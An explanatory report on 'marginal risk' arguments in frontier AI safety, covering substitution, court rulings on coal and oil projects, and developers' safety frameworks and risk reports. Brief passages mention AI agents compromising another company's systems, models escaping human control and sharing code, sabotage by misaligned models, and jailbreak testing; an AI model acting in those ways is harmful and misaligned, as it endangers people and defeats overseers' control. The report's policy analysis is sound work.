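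Suppose again that the developer has promised to hold back any model that adds more than two percentage points. It can release this one only if *s* is at least six-sevenths, or about 86%, so it is not enough to show that most criminals would use something else.

In the previous section's example, a third of the people who adopted the new model had been using the open-weight one, so adopters' average chance of success rises by about 5.7 points. Someone who would not have attempted the crime without the new model has a baseline of zero and adds the full ten points.

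An uplift trial can't measure *s*, because substitution depends on which tool people would choose for themselves, and in a trial the researchers choose for them. A developer that bans an account rarely learns which tool the user turns to next.

### Three conditions for misuse

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) set out three conditions for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a rival's level. They assume the two companies' models are equally capable. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, and don't claim the list is complete.

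One condition is that criminals know the riskier model exists and could help them. Many people use whichever chatbot is best known, and information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public. If the best-known company relaxes its safeguards, it helps people who would never have found the alternative. A company that publishes proof that a rival's model is just as dangerous may also alert criminals to that model.

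Switching models also has to be easy. Williams and colleagues think it usually is, but moving from a hosted model to an open-weight one can take hardware and technical skill, unless another company sells access to it.

People differ in how much trouble they will take to find a substitute. Suppose that, of the 1,000 people in the invented example, 100 are determined and would all switch, while only 30% of the other 900 would. The new model then raises the chance of success by one percentage point for each determined attacker and by an average of 5.9 points for each of the others. That adds about 54 successes, only one of which comes from the determined group. The substitution argument is therefore weaker for common crimes like fraud than for attacks by a determined few.

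The remaining condition is that using both models together gives no extra help. An invented crime with two stages shows how this can fail:

| Tool | First stage succeeds | Second stage succeeds | Whole crime succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| New model | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Each model for its better stage | 50% | 30% | 15% |

A developer comparing the two models on the whole crime would find a difference of one percentage point. But a criminal who already has the existing model gains six points by using both, even if substitution is complete. Testing each stage separately would reveal this gain, as long as the testers also considered combining the models.

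The company also has to judge its rival's model correctly. Williams and colleagues warn that the company may rely on publicity that exaggerates the model's abilities, or miss safeguards that the rival keeps confidential. Both mistakes raise the estimated baseline and make the company's own model look less risky. The company may have a financial reason not to look for these mistakes.

### Accidents and loss of control

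The argument is much weaker for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice or encouraging someone to attempt suicide. A criminal who is refused may search for a less careful model, but someone who asks an ordinary question about a medicine isn't trying to find a model that will give a harmful answer.

Suppose two companies each have ten million users. One company's weak safeguards allow serious harm to five users per million each year, and the other's stronger safeguards allow harm to one per million. Together they harm 60 people a year. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to match its rival's, the total rises to 100, even though its model is no riskier than one already on the market. Williams and colleagues explain that the total would stay the same only if the change exposed no more people to risky models. That could happen if a new product took all its users from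 an equally risky one.

Loss-of-control risks, meaning the risks that an AI system escapes human control, can grow with the number of systems. If each of *n* systems independently has a chance *p* of causing such an event:

*chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

If each system independently has a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1% with one system, 1.99% with two and about 9.6% with ten. One risky system therefore barely reduces the danger added by another.

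Independence is a strong assumption. Developers use similar methods, so their systems may share a flaw. If they all fail in the same circumstances, the chance that something goes wrong rises less than the formula implies. But several systems failing together might do more damage than one. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped systems could exchange code and strategies, which would make them harder to control.

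### Coal that someone else would mine

Mining and oil companies have long made the same argument about fossil fuels, and several courts have examined the evidence for it.

In 2010 the US Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land for mining, finished its impact statement on four tracts in Wyoming. The tracts held about two billion tons of coal, and leasing them would extend the lives of two mines that together produced about a fifth of the country's supply. Burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, equal to roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008. The bureau concluded that refusing the leases would make no real difference to emissions because other mines would supply the same amount of coal.

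In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), Judge Briscoe, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected this "perfect substitution" assumption as irrational and unsupported. The bureau had not shown that other mines could supply another 230 million tons a year, or at what price. It had also predicted that the replacement coal would cost more. A higher price makes gas and renewable energy more competitive, so people burn less coal.

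The bureau had also overlooked part of a government forecast it relied on. In that forecast's high-cost case, coal prices in 2030 were 52% higher than in the main forecast, and consumption was 16% lower. The bureau answered that electricity demand was growing, but total demand can grow and still be lower than it would have been with cheaper coal.

The court wanted enough data to support a reasoned choice between issuing the leases and refusing them, but it did not ask for a particular economic model. At 90% substitution, refusing them would still have cut carbon dioxide emissions from coal by about 38 million tons a year, although emissions from any replacement fuel would have offset part of that cut. The court ordered the bureau to revise its analysis but did not cancel the leases, and companies were already mining three of the four tracts.

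### Oil that changes the world price

Three years later, another US appeals court considered Liberty, an oil project off the north coast of Alaska. The site held about 120 million barrels. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management estimated that drilling would lead to 64.57 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions, measured as carbon dioxide, and not drilling would lead to 89.94 million. It reasoned that replacement oil would come from places with weaker environmental rules and travel further.

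In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt*, Judge Paez (2020) accepted a net comparison and the bureau's use of a market model to estimate what would replace oil from the Liberty project, but faulted the model for holding foreign oil consumption constant. New supply lowers the world price, so people abroad burn more oil. If refusing the project had cut foreign emissions by about 25.4 million tonnes, the claimed advantage of drilling would have disappeared.

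The bureau replied that any effect on foreign consumption would be negligible and that it lacked reliable data to estimate the effect. It cited no evidence for either claim. Researchers had already made such estimates for the Keystone XL pipeline, and one study found that including the world oil market quadrupled the estimated increase in emissions. The court required the bureau either to estimate the foreign emissions or to summarize the existing research and explain thoroughly why it could not. It cancelled the project's approval, partly because the bureau had done neither.

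An AI developer makes a similar mistake if it counts only people who switch to its model from another one and leaves out those who had not been using AI for crime.

### The Surrey oil well and the Whitehaven mine

In *Finch* (2024), the UK Supreme Court addressed an earlier step. Surrey County Council had approved an oil well without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. Landmark Chambers' *Supreme Court requires assessment of downstream environmental effects* reports that the court ruled, by three votes to two, that those emissions were an indirect effect of extracting the oil. Everyone in the case agreed that the oil would inevitably be burned. The developer therefore had to assess the emissions, wherever in the world they occurred.

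Three months later, the High Court in London applied *Finch* to a planned coal mine at Whitehaven in north-west England. The mine would produce more than 60 million tonnes of coal for steelmaking by 2049. The developer, West Cumbria Mining, had claimed that its cheaper coal would replace American coal in Britain and Europe, and that the same amount of American coal would stay in the ground. The minister had accepted that the mine would have a broadly neutral effect on emissions from steelmaking and had given permission in December 2022.

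An expert for the mine's opponents, Michael Grubb, estimated that burning the Whitehaven coal would release about 220 million tonnes of greenhouse gases. Operating the mine would release another 1.85 million after measures to reduce its emissions. Because the first figure is so large, the result depends heavily on how much American coal stays in the ground:

| Whitehaven coal that replaces American coal | Extra emissions from burning coal |
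|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 2.2 million tonnes |
| 90% | 22 million tonnes |
| 50% | 110 million tonnes |

A 1% shortfall would produce more emissions than running the mine. The company objected that Grubb had ignored the higher emissions of American mines. But even after counting those emissions and shorter shipping distances, the company later calculated that avoiding a net increase would take about 92% substitution, which means about 55 million tonnes of American coal would have to stay in the ground.

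Mr Justice Holgate (2024), in *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities*, wrote that the company had to show nearly complete substitution in Britain and Europe, and also that nobody else would buy the American coal. Its environmental statement established neither. The company's own consultants expected opportunities to sell that kind of coal in Asia to grow. The planning inspector had found only potential for "a significant degree of substitution", which doesn't support a claim of no increase.

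Holgate also distinguished two causal claims that the company had treated as one. Someone would certainly burn the Whitehaven coal, but nobody had established that the American coal would stay in the ground. The developer therefore had to assess the emissions from its own coal first, then provide separate evidence of any reduction elsewhere. Members of the public did not have to supply the missing analysis. The government conceded the case before the hearing, so the company defended the permission alone. The court found the minister's treatment of substitution inconsistent and irrational, according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court quashes Whitehaven coal mine permission*.

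A substitution argument can succeed when the facts are clear. Holgate contrasted Whitehaven with an Irish case about a cheese factory that would need 450 million litres of milk a year, about 4.5% of the national supply. The planning authority had found that the milk would come from existing sources and that farmers would produce it anyway. Opponents argued that the factory might encourage farmers to produce more, but the evidence for that was speculative.

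### What later rulings change, and what applies to AI

The two American decisions probably carry less weight today. Both relied partly on government-wide environmental regulations that no longer exist. In *Seven County* (2025), the US Supreme Court also told judges to defer more to agencies about which indirect effects to study. A court might now let an agency leave out some of the emissions that the judges in the two earlier cases wanted estimated. It would be harder to defend an agency that relied on perfect substitution without giving evidence for it.

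In Britain, a later Court of Appeal ruling clarified that *Finch* governs what an assessment must include and that the significance of the emissions is a separate judgement, according to Mondaq's *Court of Appeal emphasises that environmental rule of law is not concerned*. A government may still approve a project after acknowledging that its emissions are significant.

Substitution could be more complete for open-weight models than for coal, provided that people know about the alternative model and can run it. When a coal mine closes, other mines have to dig more to replace its output, which may raise their costs. But a million more people can download an existing open-weight model without using it up or raising its price. Hosted models are closer to coal, since serving more users takes more computing power.

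The order of proof in the Whitehaven judgment does carry over. A developer would report what people can do with its model, then give evidence about what they would have done without it. It could also publish the lowest value of *s* at which its conclusion still holds, a value that Grubb's figures gave for coal. Readers could then judge whether a value of, say, 86% was believable for the people and crime in question.

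### When each cause is enough by itself

Krueger, whose comparison with careless laboratories appears at the start of this report, would object even if the substitution were complete and the numbers were right. He grants that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that most people would accept it from someone who was putting everyone's lives at risk. Williams and colleagues make a similar comparison with aviation, where a company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

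They mention a partial exception. If several laboratories already study a virus, people may reasonably consider the added risk from one more laboratory fairly low. But those laboratories work under strict oversight, so somebody has examined the baseline.

Krueger's moral objection is easiest to see by extending his reader's calculation from the start of this report, in which each developer has an 80% chance of building a deadly AI and a 10% chance of making it safe. With *n* developers:

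*chance of catastrophe = (1 − 0.2^n) × 0.9*

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |
| 4 | 89.86% | 0.58 points |

In the three-developer case, no company is meaningfully "the third", so each can treat the other two as given and report the same 2.88 points. The three reports total 8.64 points, and no company reports the remaining 80.64 points.

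The gap is so large because any one of the developers could cause the catastrophe without the others. The gap nearly disappears when the risks are small. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97%, and the third developer adds 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third. A developer's marginal risk looks smallest when disaster is already likely without it, so the substitution argument is most reassuring to each company when the overall situation is most dangerous.

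Courts have dealt with similar harms. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause fatal cancer. Each mine owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway because of the other four. Under the usual legal test, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened "but for" their conduct, so every owner would escape liability. Some legal systems set the test aside in such cases and hold each owner liable for failing to protect the worker.

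The owners' claim can be an accurate prediction without being a valid defence. If only one owner had provided masks, the worker would still have become ill. That fact can help someone decide where to spend a limited safety budget, but it does not settle whether each owner owed the worker a mask.

### The reply from coordination

Marginal risk estimates hold other developers' behaviour fixed, but a law or an agreement could change what several of them do at once. In the three-developer example, the chance of catastrophe falls by 2.88 percentage points if one company stops alone, by 17.28 if two stop together, and by the full 89.28 if all three stop. A government deciding whether to restrict all three should therefore use the 89.28-point figure, even though each company's own report shows only the 2.88-point reduction.

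The argument can also become circular. Two companies may each say they have to continue because the other would. Both may be right, but if each would stop given a credible promise from the other to stop, their predictions are true only because neither has made that promise.

Krueger adds that when a single project is dangerous enough, its own developer has a reason not to start it. He compares this to a "stag hunt", a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but nobody wants to cooperate alone. In a "prisoner's dilemma", by contrast, each player gains by breaking an agreement even when the others keep it. Reliable information that the others are holding back may therefore be enough to secure cooperation in a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties. Companies that expect large profits and doubt the danger may be closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

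A developer can reply that no such agreement exists and that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful companies. Another reader made a similar point to Krueger, writing that people build advanced AI because they expect their participation to improve the odds of a good outcome. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the acceptance of marginal risk as a standard, not anyone's personal reasons.

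The reader's claim could be true. In the same invented example, suppose the third developer has a 50% chance of making its AI safe, compared with 10% for each of the other two, and all three are equally likely to finish first. Its entry then reduces the chance of catastrophe from 86.4% to about 76%. The break-even point is about 19%, so the third developer only has to be about twice as likely as its rivals to make its AI safe for its entry to help.

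That result depends on the newcomer's estimate of its own safety, and Williams and colleagues warn that companies may exaggerate how safe they are. It also assumes that a third competitor doesn't push the other two to hurry. A developer that believes its rivals leave it no choice can test that belief by publicly offering to hold back if they hold back too, under conditions that outsiders can check. If the rivals refuse, the developer has lost little and has better evidence for its argument.

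## What developers' policies and public rules say about the baseline

Leading developers publish safety policies that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what protections it would then need. A developer needs a baseline to decide whether a model has become dangerous, and may use a different one to decide how strong the protections must be when rivals offer similar models with weaker protections. OpenAI and Anthropic both use fixed dates in some of their danger thresholds, but let rivals' conduct influence how they respond after a model crosses a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum likewise finds that developers face the choice between a fixed and a moving baseline mainly when they decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

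### Which tools count as already available

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry depends on how much a model helps novices compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This is close to a no-AI baseline, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Because the date is fixed, rivals' releases can't raise the baseline. OpenAI repeats the threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU.

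One threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model for work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The policy explains "otherwise" in a footnote with an example from a later year, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

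Without such a date, if a rival's model could replace the specialist, no team would "otherwise" need to recruit one, and Anthropic's next model would never cross the threshold. But the date is only an example, and it applies only to this threshold. For known weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, but doesn't say compared with what.

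Other developers have used baselines that change as new models and tools become available. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 reserved its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If people can already carry out the scenario with another model, a new one doesn't uniquely enable it, however capable it is. Microsoft's framework from the same month measured a model's uplift over the tools and information then available, expressly including open-weight models. Amazon's threshold was material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools. Those tools presumably include models that anyone can download, though the threshold didn't specify this.

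Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of dangerous capability in September 2025, and version 3.1 of its framework added a new kind of capability level in April 2026. Its 2025 threshold for chemical and biological weapons referred to uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" implies a comparison, but the threshold didn't specify a baseline.

| Developer and date | Compared with | Kind of baseline |
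|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed date, close to no AI |
| Anthropic, July 2026 (novel weapons only) | For example, the best models of 2023 | Fixed date |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Not named in the threshold | Unclear |
| Meta, February 2025 | Anything else that enables the same scenario | Current models |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models | Current models |
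| Amazon, February 2025 | Other publicly available research or tools | Probably current models |

In the invented example from the start of this report, the new model adds about eight percentage points under OpenAI's comparison, seven under Anthropic's and one under Microsoft's. A reader who sees that two companies' models both fall "below the threshold" can't conclude that the models are equally safe.

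### How fast AI research would go without AI

OpenAI and Anthropic also have thresholds for models that speed up AI research itself, and these thresholds use a pace of progress as the baseline. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months.

Anthropic looks at whether the rate of progress has doubled in a way that automation may plausibly have caused. It compares the new rate with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a year at double speed multiplies it by about 81.

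In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that AI does not cross the threshold if it only keeps research at its previous pace, because a steady trend may simply continue. Suppose researchers used to make ten units of progress a year, but the remaining problems are harder and they would now make only four without AI. If they still make ten with AI, research is two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, but its pace hasn't changed. This is a reasonable choice for a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it would miss a company's growing dependence on AI to do its research.

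### OpenAI's conditions for lowering safeguards

A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. But if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust what it requires of itself. It sets four conditions, which it also summarized in its announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025):

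1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the rival's release happened as described.
2. It judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI could meet the last condition and still allow more harm than before. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to commit a crime with OpenAI's model, and its safeguards limit their success rate to 4%, while a rival's users succeed 9% of the time. OpenAI could loosen its safeguards until the rate reached 8% and still be more protective than the rival, but successful crimes would rise from 40 to 80 a year.

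The second condition, which OpenAI itself judges, should prevent this. OpenAI could meet it only if nearly all of those people would otherwise have used the rival's model with the same result. That depends on the conditions for substitution that Williams and colleagues set out.

OpenAI also considers its rivals when its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, reviewing models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how their developers protect them. The four conditions apply when OpenAI adjusts its required level of safeguards, but they don't obviously apply when the group decides that ordinary safeguards are sufficient partly because the baseline is already high. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so readers can look for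 such an argument there.

OpenAI had a good opportunity to cite its rivals when it released GPT-6 Astra, because Anthropic had already given selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In August, after OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems and early signs suggested that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in some training. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

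On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given any model. OpenAI concluded that Astra could be released because its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI didn't argue that a rival had already raised the baseline.

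### Anthropic's exceptions before 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, took competitors' actions into account only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state or other clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. If AI could help defend against this, Anthropic might substantially loosen its restrictions. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

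In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a much broader exception, which it kept through 2025. The new exception applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and that developer's actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because the risk it added would be small. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

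The two exceptions have different justifications. The 2023 exception allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules to help stop a catastrophe. The one introduced in 2024 allowed this because loosening the rules would add little risk, which is a marginal-risk argument.

Both were exceptions to a general promise. Anthropic describes the earlier policy as a commitment to reduce the absolute risk of its models to acceptable levels, regardless of what other developers did.

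### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests were less decisive than it had hoped, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the protections it expected to need for future models might be impossible for one company to provide. Its example was the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers and which RAND called "currently not possible".

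Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It could instead have defined the future requirements to be easy to meet, but it said that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as its existing ones, including filters, vetting of trusted users and security against theft. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that use or theft of its model won't make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe with such weapons. Meeting that standard would probably require security at about RAND's fourth level. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendation on its own.

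The policy doesn't prohibit arguments from marginal risk, but it makes them more costly to use. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If it finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must also publish:

- how its models and protections compare with those of competitors
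- what part the comparison played in its assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models available or developing more capable ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

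These rules bring more people into the decision and give outsiders something to criticize. But they take effect only after Anthropic has concluded that the absolute risk is high, so a company that underestimated that risk would never apply them.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to hold back in some circumstances. The first two commitments in the table concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

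| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay as needed until it does |
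| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

If two competitors have highly capable models and only one of the models is well protected, neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and not all of its competitors are careful. This may be the most likely situation. If Anthropic is ahead and delays, its commitment ends when a careless competitor catches up.

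In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might also pause in other cases, and the policy now states that it "would strongly consider" doing so. This is a statement of intent that leaves the decision with the company.

### The 2026 Risk Reports

The rewritten policy requires a public risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first. For each kind of catastrophe, Anthropic set out to assess both marginal and absolute risk. It defined marginal risk as what its systems add to the risks from other developers' systems, a definition that uses a current-models baseline.

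Anthropic defines absolute risk unusually, as the risk there would be across the industry if every developer had models and practices like its own. Suppose there are five developers whose risks are independent, and Anthropic's systems have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Absolute risk under this definition is about 0.5%, because it treats the other four as if they were like Anthropic. If each of them actually poses a 1% risk, the real total is about 4%. The definition is a good test of whether Anthropic's conduct would be acceptable as a general standard, because a careless rival can't make Anthropic look better, but it doesn't measure the danger people actually face.

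Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. It rated the risks of sabotage by its own models and of the production of known weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel weapons as low with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test", since the risks were low and staying in business let it do beneficial things. It therefore didn't need to argue that high risks were acceptable because others were already imposing them.

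METR, which had access to some unpublished material, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. This doesn't show that the risk was high. But the extra rules on marginal risk depend on Anthropic's rating of absolute risk, so a poorly supported rating leaves less confidence that the rules will apply when they should. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review.

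Anthropic published its next report on August 14, covering the period to July 15. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from very low to low. It also disclosed a gap in its use of filters against biological weapons that lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, and a rival comparing its own safeguards with Anthropic's that winter would have had little chance of finding out about it.

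In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the decision to cover both absolute and marginal risk. He noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but hadn't used it. He thought it should at least request one next time.

These decisions are the best evidence so far on whether developers use their competitor clauses. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by pointing to its safeguards, and Anthropic justified its work in February by arguing that the absolute risk was low. Neither company publicly cited a rival's weaker protections, so it remains unclear how either would prove its case if it did.

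### Who sets the pace and who sets the standard

Anthropic says it changed its policy in response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

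One objection is that the least careful developer then also sets the standard. Each company can point to its least careful rival, which has no reason to improve. OpenAI's clause partly addresses this by requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival it cites. Anthropic's answer is that its company plans apply whatever other developers do, but it can revise those plans, and it calls the goals in its published safety roadmap public targets rather than hard commitments.

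Anthropic's own record supports both sides. Anthropic reports that it introduced its current protections against chemical and biological weapons on its own and at reasonable cost. It also says its first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months. Rivals' behaviour was therefore not fixed, and one company's promise helped to change it. Anthropic can fairly reply that writing a similar policy is easy, while the security it expects to need later may be more than any single company can achieve alone.

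Its argument also depends on Anthropic being substantially safer than the companies that would take its place. In the previous section's calculation, a third developer improved the odds only if it was about twice as likely as its rivals to make its AI safe. Anthropic hasn't published evidence comparing its likelihood of doing so with its rivals', and a company is poorly placed to make that comparison itself.

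The other objection is that nobody can verify what rivals do, because companies keep much of their protection confidential. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its competitor scenarios applies. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers have made an adequate case for safety.

Until such a body exists, a company's response to unclear evidence matters. Under OpenAI's clause, safeguards stay as they are unless OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has raised the baseline. Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it has made no firm promise to wait when it knows very little about them.

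### Baselines in public rules

Governments have started to pass laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks. These laws leave most choices about the baseline to the developers, but there are exceptions.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This sets a no-AI baseline, so a developer can cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot or an open-weight model. The exclusion applies only to information, so it doesn't cover a model that carries out an attack itself.

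The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer can skip some work, including independent outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of the relevant capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer must also know of no difference between the two that could foreseeably increase the risk.

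Under the Code, a reference model must have completed the Code's own risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer will usually know this much about its own earlier models but rarely about a rival's hosted one. The rule resembles NICE's refusal to compare new drugs with those it is still evaluating. The rule's weak point is that it allows older models, which may never have had a comparable assessment.

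Elsewhere the Code accepts any open-weight model as a comparator, exempting a developer from its security requirements for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could download. That is usually right, though a model that is weaker overall may still be better at one stage of a crime. The exemption also covers more hosted models as open-weight models improve.

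In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of its guidelines on the misuse of foundation models. The draft recommended a marginal-risk approach, which means considering the risks a model may pose beyond those of existing models and other technology. This is broadly the current-models baseline that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had used six months earlier. The draft was not binding, and it left developers to decide which existing models to compare with.

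A voluntary US government review of new models, introduced in 2026, reportedly excludes open-weight models. If so, it covers hosted models, which their developers can still restrict after a bad result, but not the models that nobody can recall once they are released. CAISI does test some open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But a developer that uses the best open-weight model as its baseline may be using one that no government examined before its release.

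## How a moving baseline lets risk accumulate

A developer that releases a model slightly riskier than any already available raises the baseline for the next developer. If everyone measures only the increase over the riskiest existing model, each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this baseline drift "risk creep".

Suppose 2% of attempts at a crime succeed before the first model is released. A rule lets each new model raise the success rate by up to one percentage point over the riskiest model already available, and every developer uses the full allowance.

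| Release | Success rate | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Fifth | 7% | 1 point | 5 points |
| Sixth | 8% | 1 point | 6 points |
| Tenth | 12% | 1 point | 10 points |

After ten releases, an attempt is six times as likely to succeed as at the start, even though every release followed the rule. A cap of five percentage points above the starting level would have allowed the first five models and stopped the sixth.

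### Why a limit on each release isn't enough

The speed of the drift depends on two things:

*rise per year = number of releases that set a new high × average rise per release*

A per-release limit restricts the size of each increase in risk but not the number of releases. Suppose the limit is one percentage point and a developer has a model that would raise the success rate from 2% to 5%. The limit would block that release, but the developer could publish a weaker version at 3%, then one at 4%, then the full model, and each would pass because it is compared with the one before. This can happen without anyone planning it, because developers already improve their models through frequent small updates. Cutting the limit to half a point slows the drift only if developers don't respond by releasing twice as often.

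Adding developers has the same effect. A single company with two releases a year would take five years to raise the rate from 2% to 12%. Five such companies, taking turns setting the new high, would do it in one year, and each could say it had added only two percentage points.

Risk can grow faster when the limit is a percentage of the previous model's risk. If the rate starts at 2% and each model may be a quarter riskier than the last, the first model adds half a point and the tenth adds 3.7, bringing the rate to 18.6%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to this kind of exponential growth. It especially objects to developers justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one, which it calls "a slippery slope".

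A release can also raise the baseline without its developer claiming that it adds little risk. Williams and colleagues note that Meta's 2025 framework let the company weigh a model's benefits when deciding how to release it, if the model fell below the most serious risk category. Meta might accept weaker protections because of those benefits. A rival could then use Meta's model as its baseline without having to show that its own model had any benefits.

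Risk doesn't have to accumulate, because software companies fix flaws and developers can withdraw hosted models. If better defences lowered the success rate by one percentage point after every release, it would stay near 2%. But a developer that compares its model only with the current best would report the same one-point increase whether or not defences had improved, so its reports wouldn't show whether the overall rate was rising.

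### What researchers and developers have said about drift

One of Alaga and Chen's concerns in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* is a shift towards current-models baselines, under which each model looks safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

The first of their three recommendations is that developers state which baseline they use. Developers don't do this consistently now, though it would take only a sentence. Readers could then see when a developer had switched from a no-AI baseline one year to a current-models baseline the next.

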